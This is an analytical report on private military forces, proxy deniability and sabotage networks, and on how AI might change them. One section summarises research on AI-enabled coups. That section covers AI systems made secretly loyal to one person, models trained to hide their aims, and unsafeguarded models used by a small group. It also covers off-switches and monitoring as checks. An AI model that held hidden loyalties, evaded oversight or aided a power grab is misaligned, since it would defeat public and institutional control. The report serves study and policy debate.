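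Criminals have taken up AI quickly in ordinary fraud. The City of London Police counted 956 AI-linked frauds in 2025/26, up from 193, according to an AMLP Forum headline. Some of the rise may come from police getting better at recognising AI. Defrauding a customer is a different task from financing an army, but the skills overlap, since both can involve false identities and convincing documents.

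If AI speeds up front-company networks and the authorities pursuing them equally, the effects could cancel out. Suppose a network needs six weeks to set up a new front company, and the authorities need 78 weeks to find and sanction each one. The network lacks a working company for 6 weeks out of every 84, or 7 percent of the time. If AI cut the setup time to one week, that share would fall to about 1 percent. If AI instead cut the authorities' time to 13 weeks, the share would rise to 32 percent. With both changes, it would be 7 percent again.

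These numbers are invented, and in practice neither side could speed up every step. AI can fill in a company's forms, but a bank still has to accept the company as a customer. Investigators may find a front company in an afternoon, and a government must then decide whether to act on the evidence, perhaps against a friendly state.

Anomaly detection, which flags payments unlike those of similar businesses, is also weak here because an honest gold trader in a war zone may deal in cash, change suppliers often and receive large sums at irregular intervals. Software trained on ordinary companies would flag that trader along with the front company. Tracing ownership seems more promising against a network like Prigozhin's, because the same lawyers and companies kept reappearing.

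### Drone parts and explosives

Many drone parts come from consumer markets. Hobbyists, farmers and film crews buy similar motors, cameras and batteries, so a customs officer has little reason to stop a small parcel of them. The guided force in the earlier example would need about 430 drones a month to make ten hits a day. Orders of that size are easier to notice, though a force with a government client could place them openly.

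A force with a 3D printer can make its own frames and brackets, but it still has to buy motors, chips and batteries. AI could help someone adapt a printed design, but it would not make those parts easier to obtain. The Working Group's main concern about printed weapons is that mercenaries could sell them to raise money.

Explosives are harder to buy. They have few lawful buyers, and governments usually license their sale and transport. A group without a government's support also has to find a seller who will not inform on it. Handling explosives takes training, and even police and soldiers with government support have died in accidents with explosive drones in Haiti.

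Private forces have obtained arms through corruption and theft. GICJ's *The 57th Session of the Human Rights Council*, which summarises an earlier Working Group report, describes mercenaries who seized weapons in battle, looted badly guarded arsenals or bribed the officials in charge of them. Others bought from illegal brokers. In many cases, states forged arms certificates or issued them illegally. AI could produce better forgeries, but a corrupt official can supply a genuine certificate, which forgery-detection software would not flag.

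### Small, medium and large forces

For a group of a dozen people with a few drones, money is seldom the main obstacle. The $144,000 drive would have bought fewer than 100 guided drones at the Shrike's price, but that is plenty for a few attacks. A saboteur paid to start one fire needs far less money. Explosives and people who can handle them are harder to find than money, and AI-assisted fraud could make such a group richer without solving either problem.

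A force of about 200, like EO's in Sierra Leone, needs a client who keeps paying. EO charged $2 million a month at first, more than the roughly $1.3 million a month that the hundreds of wallets on that fundraising platform took in together, and its client fell far behind on payments. Savings on pilots, planners or helicopters would lower the bill, but they would not make a bankrupt government solvent. A company that accepted a mine instead of cash would still have to run it at a profit.

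A force as large as Wagner was in Ukraine needs a state to fund and supply it. Wagner's pay alone cost about 40 times as much as EO's whole force, before adjusting for inflation, and it needed more artillery ammunition than any consumer market could provide. In early 2023 Prigozhin publicly accused the defence ministry of withholding shells from his men. He had mines in Africa and billions of rubles in state contracts, but he could not buy enough shells elsewhere.

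## Recruitment, loyalty and refusal

A patron who hires fighters has to recruit them and keep paying them. Even then, they may refuse an order, desert, talk to a journalist or turn on the patron, as happened in June 2023 when Yevgeny Prigozhin sent some of his Wagner Group fighters towards Moscow. These risks make a human force difficult to run, but they also give the public some protection from it. Replacing the fighters with machines might spare the patron these difficulties, but it would also remove that protection.

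### Wagner's mutiny

The mutiny grew out of a dispute over who employed Wagner's fighters. In February 2023 the state had cut off the group's access to Russian prisons, one of its main sources of recruits, from which it had taken an estimated 40,000 men. Then a defence ministry order required all volunteers to sign contracts with the military by 1 July. According to RUSI's *Prigozhin's Rebellion*, signing would have put Wagner's men under the defence minister's command and essentially dissolved the group. International Crisis Group (2023) suggests that Prigozhin may have hoped to win Putin's backing against the minister and Russia's top general.

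On 23 June Prigozhin announced a "March for Justice". His men took over a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove north. RUSI's *Wagner's March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake* recounts that within 24 hours Russian aircraft were bombing Wagner's men only a few hours from Moscow. The column stopped about 200 km from the capital. According to the New Statesman, Prigozhin was not trying to seize power and did not know what he would do if his men got through. He accepted exile in Belarus in return for a promise not to prosecute him, and died in a plane crash in Russia two months later.

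Wagner's men marched against the generals of the state that paid them, but Prigozhin could not count on his whole force either. Some of the men stayed out of the mutiny, and the deal that ended it allowed them to sign contracts with the Defence Ministry. Janes (2023) reports that the Kremlin let Wagner's personnel choose between returning to civilian life, signing with the ministry and moving to Belarus. The Kremlin could break up the force this way because each man decided for himself.

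### Colombians in Sudan

Most private forces can't recruit from prisons, so they have to hire. Colombia has many suitable recruits because thousands of its soldiers retire every year, relatively young and on low pensions. According to MercoPress' *UN warns* (2026), UN experts estimate that foreign recruiters hired more than 10,000 Colombians over the past decade, nearly all of them former soldiers or police, with offers of $2,000 to $6,000 a month.

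Some of them went to Sudan to fight for the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the country's army since 2023. Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (2026) traces their recruitment to A4SI, an employment agency in Bogotá. Global Security Services Group, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), appears to have hired them. The UAE denies giving the RSF any support.

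Estimates of the number of Colombian mercenaries vary widely. An RSF general who defected in April 2026 said the RSF had recruited about 150, according to Sudan Tribune's *Defecting general says Sudan’s RSF recruited 150 Colombian mercenaries* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports at least 300. ADF Magazine, summarising an August 2026 investigation by the Financial Times, reports that the Abu Dhabi company sent about 2,000. The general may have known of only part of the force, and the highest figure presumably includes everyone who was ever sent.

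Not all the recruits knew where they were going. One told Human Rights Watch that he had signed up to guard oil installations and that nobody had told him he was going to a war zone. Another, who travelled in 2025, said, "They did tell us that we were going to a war." By then the Colombian press had exposed the operation, which may have made it less useful to deceive recruits.

La Silla Vacía, the Colombian news site that broke the story, interviewed four men who had returned. One of them, whom it calls Héctor, had also expected to guard oil facilities. In Benghazi, Libya, men he took for Libyan soldiers collected the recruits' passports and told them the only way home was to finish the journey to the RSF. The recruiters never paid the promised bonuses of $5,000 every two months, which would almost have doubled a private's pay of $2,600 a month. All four men asked to go home soon after they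 arrived. Héctor thought about 80 had managed to leave, but some 300 replacements had come since.

Refusal therefore reduced the force's numbers but did not stop it. The men were also cheap. Paying 300 privates $2,600 a month each would cost $780,000 a month, slightly less than the guided drones needed for ten hits a day in the earlier example. A patron would save little on wages by replacing the men with machines, so machines would appeal more because they would not refuse orders or talk about what they had done.

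Recruiters can also select for obedience. One Colombian told the Financial Times that the project had started with Salvadorans who "lacked discipline", whereas he and his countrymen were "used to following orders". A contractor told Human Rights Watch that he had trained RSF recruits, many of them young children. A survivor of the RSF's capture of El Fasher in October 2025 described uniformed foreigners standing beside fighters who were killing civilians, and Human Rights Watch believes the foreigners were most likely Colombians. People can refuse to take part in atrocities. Many of those tricked into going to Sudan objected to the danger and the missing pay, but it is unclear how many objected to what the RSF was doing.

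### Recruiting online

A4SI looked for drone operators, snipers and translators through its website, group chats and town-hall meetings, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Transnational Network Recruiting Colombians to Fight in Sudan’s Civil War*. RUSI, whose researcher Joana de Deus Pereira took part in the UN experts' visit to Colombia, reports that recruiters frequently used deceptive online platforms and social media.

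A retired military drone specialist described an attempt to recruit him in AFP's *From the Andes to Darfur*. He received a WhatsApp message asking whether any veterans wanted work. A man who said he was a former air force colonel offered him a job in Dubai, then said in a later call that Dubai was only a stopover on the way to "Africa". The specialist turned the job down after he asked a friend who worked in the Emirates, who told him he would probably end up in Sudan.

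These accounts describe ordinary messaging and personal contacts, not AI. A language model could help a recruiter search public profiles for former soldiers, write to each in a suitable style, answer their questions at any hour and produce a convincing website for a new agency. This would probably help a newcomer more than A4SI, whose co-founder is a retired colonel and whose offers already spread by word of mouth among veterans. It might help most with one-off jobs such as sabotage, for which patrons already hire strangers online. But a better-written message would not have got past the drone specialist's friend, and better messages would not increase the supply of trained snipers.

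AI has had a clearer role in exposing the recruitment. Human Rights Watch ran image-recognition models on satellite pictures to help identify where contractors had filmed the videos they posted.

### How many people can keep a secret

The contracts were meant to keep the men quiet. One barred the contractor from commenting publicly or privately on his work, under threat of civil and criminal action under Emirati law, but the operation became public within months. One recruit, Christian Lombana, posted a TikTok video from the Libyan desert. Days later, a militia allied with the Sudanese army ambushed his convoy, found his passport and published footage of it. The recruits suspected that Libyan officials had given away their position, so the video may not have led to the ambush.

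Researchers also used phone data to follow more than 40 devices with Spanish-language settings from Abu Dhabi through Somalia to Darfur. The data led them to a military training site in the Emirati town of Ghiyathi, DW reports. Human Rights Watch used contractors' videos to identify a base in the same town.

In a simple model, a plan involves n people, and each of them exposes it, deliberately or by accident, with probability q. If they act independently, the chance that the plan stays secret is (1 − q)^n, which falls as n grows.

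| Chance that each person exposes the plan | 20 people | 200 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% | Almost zero |
| 5% | 36% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

If each person has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, cutting the group from 200 people to 20 raises the chance of secrecy from 13 to 82 percent. If that 1 percent risk recurs every month, the group of 20 has only a 13 percent chance of keeping the plan secret for ten months.

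In reality, people in the same force do not act independently. They share a commander, a level of pay and perhaps a cause, so a group tends to be discreet or indiscreet as a whole. Suppose that in half of all groups nobody ever talks, and that in the other half each person has a 2 percent chance of doing so. The average is still 1 percent, but 200 people now keep the secret 51 percent of the time. For 20 people the figure is 83 percent, hardly higher than before. The simple formula therefore makes large groups look leakier than they are and exaggerates what a plotter gains by using fewer people. (The reason is that (1 − q)^n is a convex function of q, so its average over different groups is never lower than its value at the average q.)

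A commander can keep most members ignorant of the plan, as happened to the recruits who expected to guard oil, so the people able to reveal it may be far fewer than the whole force. But the formula leaves out outsiders, who may discover the plan by capturing documents, tracking phones or noticing unusual purchases. If outsiders have an independent 50 percent chance of discovering it, a plan involving 20 people survives only 41 percent of the time, even at q = 1 percent.

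Exposure doesn't always stop a force either. After the press reports, the network kept sending men but switched from the Libyan route to one through Somalia and Chad. A force backed by a friendly government can often survive publicity, though former members may later become witnesses in court. Secrecy matters much more to someone building a force to overthrow the government of the country where it is based.

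### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power illegally, including in an established democracy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper.

They start from the point that even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. But a plotter does not need all of them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and important buildings to convince the army that they have already won. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could be enough if the rest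 did nothing. Prigozhin held a headquarters, but the air attacks on his men made it obvious that part of the military was still fighting for the government.

The three researchers then assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They say such systems were far beyond what existed in April 2025. A leader who had them could replace people who might refuse orders, because the machines would not refuse.

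Military robots could be loyal to a single person. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and could insist that the robots obey his orders. If their designers had not decided how they should respond to illegal orders, the robots might obey those too.

The loyalty could also be hidden. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with AI systems. He could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. An army might then buy robots that had passed every safety test but would later follow his orders. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and his colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover.

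Finally, a few people might have the most capable AI to themselves. Few companies can afford to develop such systems, and they use new models internally for months before releasing them. Executives or senior officials might also demand versions without safeguards. They could then use large numbers of AI strategists, weapons designers and hackers that nobody else could match.

### Building a private army

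Most routes to a coup in the Forethought argument involve taking over autonomous systems that a state's military has already deployed. A leader could give orders to robots designed to obey him, a developer could activate a loyalty hidden in the systems, or a hacker could seize control. In the remaining route, which is closest to a private army, someone with exclusive access to advanced AI could secretly build a new force, even if the military had deployed no autonomous systems.

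Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that building a significant private army is virtually impossible today, because it takes many people a long time and the authorities would notice and shut it down. They think AI could shorten the work and remove the need for so many people. A single AI project might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots could then manufacture the weapons. In one of their scenarios, a company builds a vast number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones to attack key officials.

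In that scenario, though, anyone can see the factories. The company hides only its decision to make weapons, so it would have to finish them before anyone could react. A plotter without a huge legitimate business would have to hide the land, machinery, electricity and explosives from the start. The plotter would also need suppliers who didn't ask questions or didn't understand what they were selling.

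The repair crews are another obstacle. In the earlier example of 100 hits a day, swarm software cut the operators to three, but eight people still had to prepare and launch the drones. General-purpose robots could in principle do this work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

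Developments since April 2025 support the digital parts of the argument more than the physical ones. By December 2026 an AI agent could compromise a defended simulated network without help, which makes the hacking route more plausible. Russia and Ukraine are testing drones that choose their own targets, but people still have to prepare and repair the drones.

A small force could still do serious damage without a robot factory. Ukraine's security service hit 41 aircraft with 117 quadcopters, and a similar number of drones might kill much of a government. But killing ministers would not be enough to replace them. Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because of widespread opposition. He thinks powerful AI could change this by doing the work of people who refuse to cooperate with the new rulers. That would take AI able to run much of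 a country, which is a much stronger assumption than the drone attack requires.

### Off-switches and unlawful orders

Replacing soldiers with software gives the software's maker new power over the force. A supplier could disable the weapons remotely, withhold an update or build in loyalty to itself. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that people control and that works even if the AI does not behave as intended. Such a switch would help a government stop a rebellious force if the government had access to it. But it would also attract hackers, and a private buyer would have good reason to look for weapons without one.

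The buyer could build its own system from open-weight models, which no developer can switch off. But then it would need engineers to adapt and maintain the software. They would understand what they were building, and any of them could expose it.

Military AI might also refuse orders. Davidson and his colleagues want it to obey the law and reject orders to break it. More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. They concede that such rules are hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and a plotter could make an illegal order look lawful. Officers may also be reluctant to trust a weapon that checks whether their orders are legal. Military systems in 2025 were designed to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for ensuring that attacks were legal.

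Refusal protects even less against a private force, because whoever builds the force can choose software that never refuses. A4SI's recruiters could look for obedient men, but those men could still change their minds in Sudan. A state can demand lawful behaviour from the companies that sell it weapons, but it has little influence over a group that downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

Other proposed safeguards divide control among more people. A state would buy its military AI from several suppliers that use different underlying models, and no one person could command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Large operations would need approval from several officials. AI companies would log how people use their most powerful models, and the models would alert outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup.

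A powerful leader could abolish these rules before breaking them. Forethought replies that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many potential plotters may also be opportunists, who would act only if they happened to have the means. This reply is reasonable for governments and large AI companies, where many people would notice the rules changing. The rules offer much less protection against a small group that never accepted them. The most useful proposal against a private force is probably closer oversight of factories that could quickly switch to making weapons.

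### Whether a patron gains control

A patron might also prefer machines because they are less likely to follow a rebellious commander. If Wagner had consisted of 20 technicians and a fleet of drones, the defence ministry could have watched all 20, and Prigozhin would have had no column of men to lead.

This would have helped the Kremlin only if it held the access codes. If Prigozhin's company had held them, he would have controlled every weapon at once, with no subordinates who could refuse to take part. The Kremlin could not have broken up the force by offering each fighter a contract. A force with fewer commanders is easier to watch, but each commander's loyalty matters more.

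Disputes over money would change too. When the Colombians did not receive their bonuses, some went home and others kept fighting. A supplier that rented out the control software could stop the whole force as soon as a payment was late, giving it more leverage than Executive Outcomes had when it threatened to leave Sierra Leone.

The patron would be safest if it owned the machines, held the codes and employed people who could run the system without the contractor. But those arrangements would leave evidence of who was in charge, which is a problem for a patron that wants deniability.

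## How states deny what their proxies do

Every order, payment or inspection that helps a patron control a proxy may later help show that the patron was in charge. A patron that keeps its distance is harder to identify but has less control over the proxy. AI could ease this trade-off because software can pass on instructions without a human handler who might reveal them, although software also keeps records that could expose the patron.

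### The bargain between patron and proxy

In *Use of mercenaries as a means of violating human rights* (A/80/329, 2025), the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries notes that international law has no workable definition of a proxy. The Working Group instead describes three arrangements. In direct delegation, the patron commands the proxy. In orchestration, the patron supports a proxy that makes more of its own decisions. In sanctioning, which here means permitting, the patron deliberately ignores activity that suits it. A patron that only permits an attack leaves much less evidence than one that orders it, but has fewer ways to prevent an attack it does not want.

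A state can use a proxy to compete for territory or resources without confronting another state directly. The Working Group reports that some states present the companies that work for them as ordinary private businesses, and that some laws punish people who disclose joint operations. The European Union, responding to a different report, complained in EEAS's *EU Statement* (2025) that the Working Group conflates private military companies with mercenaries. That criticism matters less here because either can serve as a proxy.

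Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the patron) pays an agent (the proxy) to do something, but the two want different things, and the agent knows more about its own abilities and efforts. A mining company may want its mine guarded cheaply, while the guards would like the threat to last as long as their contract. The principal can reduce the problem by choosing its agents more carefully, paying by results or monitoring the work. All of these cost money, and they also create evidence, which is a drawback for a patron that wants deniability.

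Suppose a handler offers a recruit a payment w to start a fire, and the recruit considers the risk of prison as bad as losing an amount c. The recruit could instead send a fake video of a fire. If the handler detects fakes with probability p and pays nothing for them, the recruit expects w − c from a real fire and (1 − p)w from a fake one. The real fire is better for the recruit only if pw is greater than c. If w is €1,000 and c is €600, the handler has to catch more than 60 percent of fakes. If the handler pays €3,000, catching just over 20 percent is enough.

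A patron can therefore pay more or check more, and checking often means involving another person. In September 2024 a network run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, twice tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine. According to *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a study from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, the network also sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage. This gave the GRU better information but added another person investigators could find.

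### Denials that nobody believes

In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as ones whose sponsor would not be evident, and which the government could "plausibly disclaim" if they were uncovered. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that such deniability has long been flimsy, especially when the operation is a small war. A denial is plausible if the state's role is neither apparent nor acknowledged. They use the term "implausible deniability" for cases where the role is apparent but the state still denies it, as the US did in the wars in Laos, Angola and Afghanistan.

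Such a denial can still be useful because a covert operation has several audiences. The targeted government often has to know who is responsible to feel any pressure. Frank Wisner, a senior CIA official, explained the agency's operations in Indonesia by saying it was time to hold President Sukarno's "feet to the fire". Voters at home may approve of the operation. President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 percent after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, although the public often rallies behind a president in a crisis. Denial also lets leaders avoid some of the constitutional checks on an acknowledged war.

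The most important audience for a denial may be a rival power. Cormac and Aldrich cite work by the political scientist Austin Carson, who found that keeping violence half secret can prevent escalation. A government that knows who attacked its forces may prefer not to say so, because a public accusation would put it under pressure to retaliate.

Historians can study only the operations that came to light, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often denials are implausible. Cormac and Aldrich accept that some operations have stayed secret. *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action* (Duffield, 2024) explains the record differently, arguing that states use covert action to influence the stories about threats that matter to the audiences they depend on for power. On either account, a denial does not have to convince everyone.

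### Russia's denials about Wagner

Russia denied its links to the Wagner Group for years. In January 2020 President Putin said that any Russians fighting in Libya did not represent the Russian state or receive money from it. Yevgeny Prigozhin denied any connection with Wagner until September 2022, when he announced that he had founded it in 2014. After the 2023 mutiny, Putin acknowledged that the state had funded Wagner. The sums he gave covered only the previous year, so he did not strictly admit paying for the fighters in Libya, but the earlier denials were no longer credible. A few weeks later he said that Wagner did not exist, because Russian law did not provide for private military companies.

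In February 2018, American forces killed many pro-government fighters, including Wagner men, near the Syrian town of Khasham. Russian commanders had told the Americans that the force was not theirs. Neither Washington nor Moscow believed that Wagner was unconnected to Russia, but the denial let both avoid treating the battle as a clash between their armies.

Kempkey and colleagues make a similar argument about eastern Ukraine. Russia fought there through proxies from 2014 without a wider confrontation with NATO, and the conflict escalated in February 2022, when Russia abandoned the proxy model and invaded openly. This is weaker evidence than the battle in Syria, because Russia's aims had also grown by 2022, and Ukraine's allies would not have accepted an attempt to take Kyiv, however deniable.

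Moscow gave up most of its deniability for firmer control with Africa Corps, whose personnel have contracts with the Russian state. It probably lost little by doing so, because the host governments invited the force and Russia therefore has less to deny. The Wagner mutiny had also shown how much harm an independent commander could do.

Russia took control of Prigozhin's propaganda business without acknowledging it. Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado (2026), in *Prigozhin's influence network taken over by the intelligence service*, report that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service now oversees the business and funds it through two front companies. At least 17 of its people had worked in Prigozhin's network. The network calls itself the "Company" and has opened five offices abroad. In July 2024 it sent seven "Russian specialists" to help Bolivia's president, Luis Arce.

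### Saboteurs hired online

Deniability matters more in Europe, where Russia's proxies act without the consent of the governments whose territory they attack. On the night of 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London and filmed it. One of the units held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment for Ukraine. The video went to Dylan Earl, a young man who had recruited others for Wagner. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that British investigators found the three arsonists did not know they were working for Russia. Moscow denies outsourcing such attacks.

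Sahuquillo writes that Wagner reached Earl through the messaging app Telegram, but ICCT lists him among the pro-Kremlin volunteers who approached Russian intelligence themselves. In October 2025, a British court sentenced five men for the attack.

ICCT and the think tank GLOBSEC have counted 151 incidents linked to Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. Their earlier study counted 110 up to July 2025, as DW reported. Of the 41 incidents added since, only 12 took place after July 2025. The other 29 were older, and researchers could link them to Russia only once investigations had finished or new evidence had emerged. A denial may therefore need to hold for only a year or two, until public attention has moved on.

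German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified the perpetrators. ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. The 320 must include some ordinary crimes and false alarms, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how much Russian sabotage goes undetected.

The counts also depend on politics. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* notes that countries on NATO's eastern flank blame Russia sooner and more explicitly than many Western European governments. Poland has the most incidents in the ICCT data (31), which may partly reflect its greater willingness to name Russia.

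About 95 percent of the 172 perpetrators that ICCT identified had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Money was their most important motive. The term "disposable" agents, which officials and journalists often use for them, is only partly accurate. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) found that, in a separate dataset of 145 people, more than a third had taken part in several operations and more than a quarter had worked in several countries. Russian intelligence officers used handlers and intermediaries to keep their distance from these recruits.

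Recruiters find people on Telegram, TikTok and Viber, and in gaming communities. When some participants in a RUSI workshop posed as recruits on Telegram, the recruiters asked only for a copy of a passport or basic personal details, which they did not verify, and then offered a list of tasks to choose from. Pay varies widely.

| Task | Offer or payment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars | RUSI |
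| A video of vandalism against a mosque in Britain | £100 | ICCT |
| Installing a camera | $400 | RUSI |
| Reconnaissance in Poland | About $600 in Bitcoin | RUSI |
| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 | ICCT |
| Setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius | €10,000 promised, a used vehicle received | RUSI |
| Murder | Up to $10,000 | RUSI |

Several saboteurs received no pay. This keeps the campaign cheap, but a cheated recruit has little reason to protect the handler.

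Some of the people recruiting saboteurs for Russia in Europe used to work for Wagner. They once signed up fighters in poor Russian regions and now look for Europeans who need money, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times. Western officials said Russia turned to such agents after European countries expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* adds that these intermediaries let the GRU expand its campaign cheaply, but with less competence and secrecy.

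Courts have convicted a growing number of recruits. In October 2025 a Polish court convicted three Ukrainians of sabotage in Poland and the Baltic states. In July 2026 another Polish court jailed a Russian activist and his wife for spying for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and taking part in a parcel bomb plot (The Moscow Times, *Polish Court Jails Russian Activist and Wife for Spying for FSB*, 2026). In August 2026 a German court convicted a Ukrainian over links to a Russian sabotage plot (Euronews, *Ukrainian national convicted by German court over links to Russian sabotage plot*, 2026).

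The people who give the orders are harder to prosecute than the people who carry them out. In May 2025 a British court sentenced members of a Bulgarian spy ring, but Jan Marsalek, who directed them, remains a fugitive.

### How AI could make denial easier

The research on these networks describes human recruiters, not AI. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence think tank, calls mass recruitment on social media "trash fishing" because it seldom works but costs very little. Language models could lower the cost further by holding thousands of conversations at once in any major language, each under a false identity suited to the recruit.

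Handlers already mislead recruits about why a target was chosen. ICCT reports that after one arson attempt failed, handlers posted a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. An AI model could invent such a story for each recruit. This would do little to stop recruits from identifying their patron, since many already know only an account name. Deniability would improve more if AI replaced the handlers and intermediaries, who know more and can testify.

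Contacting more people also raises the risk of detection. If one in every 500 people who reply is an undercover police officer or a journalist, a recruiter who holds 50 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of meeting at least one, while an AI system that holds 5,000 is almost certain to. The investigators might learn nothing about who runs the system, but they could warn its targets and look for accounts that used the same phrases or wallets.

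AI could also produce false evidence about who carried out an attack. In one case described at the RUSI workshop, a saboteur had written a social media post in advance blaming the damage on public anger at a town's support for Ukraine. With AI, a patron could add fake witnesses and videos, or dismiss a genuine video as synthetic.

The same tools would help recruits cheat their handlers. OCCRP found a post showing sabotage in Romania that had never happened. In the earlier example, the handler paid €1,000 and had to catch 60 percent of fakes. If better fakes cut the detection rate to 20 percent, the handler would have to pay more than €3,000 for each real fire or find another way to check, such as sending someone to look, which would add a witness.

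Drones keep the attacker away from the scene. According to ICCT, Polish authorities say the GRU planned to use drones carrying cans of explosives in Poland, Germany and Lithuania, including during matches of the 2024 European football championship. An unmarked drone built from common hobbyist parts reveals little about who sent it. If it navigates by itself, investigators also have no pilot's radio signal to trace.

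Autonomy also lets a patron claim that the machine made a mistake. But a state that blames a software error for an attack on a petrol station has more or less admitted that it, or someone it supports, sent the drone. The excuse would therefore help a patron whose role is already apparent and who wants to deny only that it meant to kill civilians.

### How investigators could make it harder

An autonomous drone has to carry its instructions on board. Investigators could read those on the Zaporizhzhia drone because nobody had encrypted them, but a more careful sender would do so. Recovered parts are less useful for identifying the sender, since investigators can often trace them only as far as a reseller.

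AI can help investigators analyze public evidence, as it did with the videos Colombian fighters posted from Sudan. A force made up mostly of machines would leave fewer videos and phone signals, though satellites could still photograph its vehicles and launch sites.

AI companies' records might hold the most revealing new evidence. A developer that runs a model on its own computers may have a customer's payment details and the full text of their instructions, including any false identities the model used. If a handler used such a service, investigators with a court order could read the plan in the handler's own words. A careful intelligence service would avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines. But Schuurman found in *Russia's low-level agents* that Russian officers had been inconsistent about security, which limits Moscow's ability to claim ignorance. They would probably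 make mistakes with AI too, as they have with Telegram.

Investigators also need access to the technical evidence. The UN Working Group's call for submissions on private forces' technology, published by Small Wars Journal, lists secrecy, classification and limited access to such evidence among the barriers to attribution.

One careless choice about payment can link a state's proxies to each other. In a case that RUSI describes and investigators attributed to the GRU, three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in Tether, a crypto-asset tied to the dollar, from the same wallet. Analysts traced the money to a single source, probably a broker in Ukraine who exchanged cash for crypto-assets. The payments showed that three apparently separate recruits belonged to one operation, though they did not by themselves identify the GRU. The account comes from someone in the blockchain-tracing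 industry, which has an interest in publicising its successes.

In the other case, a Canadian teenager, Laken Pavan, received about $600 in Bitcoin in 2024 for reconnaissance in Poland. Analysts traced the money to a mining pool, in which thousands of people combine their computing power to earn new Bitcoin and share the proceeds. The pool's payments did not show which of them had funded Pavan. Investigators believe that his recruiter worked for the FSB, but tracing the payments did not confirm this.

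Governments can blame a state before the public evidence is complete. In early August 2026, a drone with a detonator turned up near a Ukrainian transport aircraft at Germany's Leipzig/Halle airport, which Ukrainian planes carrying military supplies had used. The German government formally named Russia as responsible, according to the Greek news site Madata. Reports that investigators had identified two suspects came later.

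Published accounts of the men still differed weeks later. The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026) describes them as a Russian national and a Belarusian national. Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe, describes a man born in Russia with a Latvian passport and a man from Belarus with a Russian one. Germany may have had secret intelligence that settled the matter, but outsiders have to decide how far to trust its government, which makes it easier for Moscow to keep denying the attack.

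### Could AI leave less room for denial?

Kempkey and colleagues consider what would happen if deniability disappeared. The Cold War produced dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the superpowers. They attribute the absence of direct war partly to communication between the two governments, shared recognition of nuclear red lines, and decisions that took hours instead of seconds. They also credit the fact that a proxy's actions did not follow automatically from its patron's orders.

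Slack in a patron's control over its proxy usually harms the patron, but in a crisis it can protect everyone. If a militia's crew shoots down another power's aircraft, the patron can say that the crew acted alone, and has time to restrain the militia. This claim would be harder to believe if an autonomous air-defence system that the patron had built and kept updated shot down the aircraft. The other side's automated systems might also respond before the two governments had spoken. Kempkey and colleagues therefore argue that autonomy and shorter decision times could reduce both deniability and slack.

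Kempkey and colleagues also write that AI makes involvement in proxy wars "cheaper and more deniable", which seems to contradict their argument that autonomy can make a patron's role harder to deny. Both claims could be true, but of different weapons. Almost anyone could have built a small drone from consumer parts, whereas only a few states could have supplied an advanced air-defence system. The argument about lost deniability is still mostly theoretical, since the paper gives no case in which autonomy exposed a patron. Kempkey and colleagues say the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war may be small, and they are more confident that the risk would rise than about how much it would rise.

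They are less sure that AI could shorten the decades of training, funding and arms supplies it takes to build a proxy network. In their analysis of catastrophic terrorism, they give this the lowest confidence of the three routes they examine. They know of no case in which AI has let groups coordinate in a way that was previously impossible.

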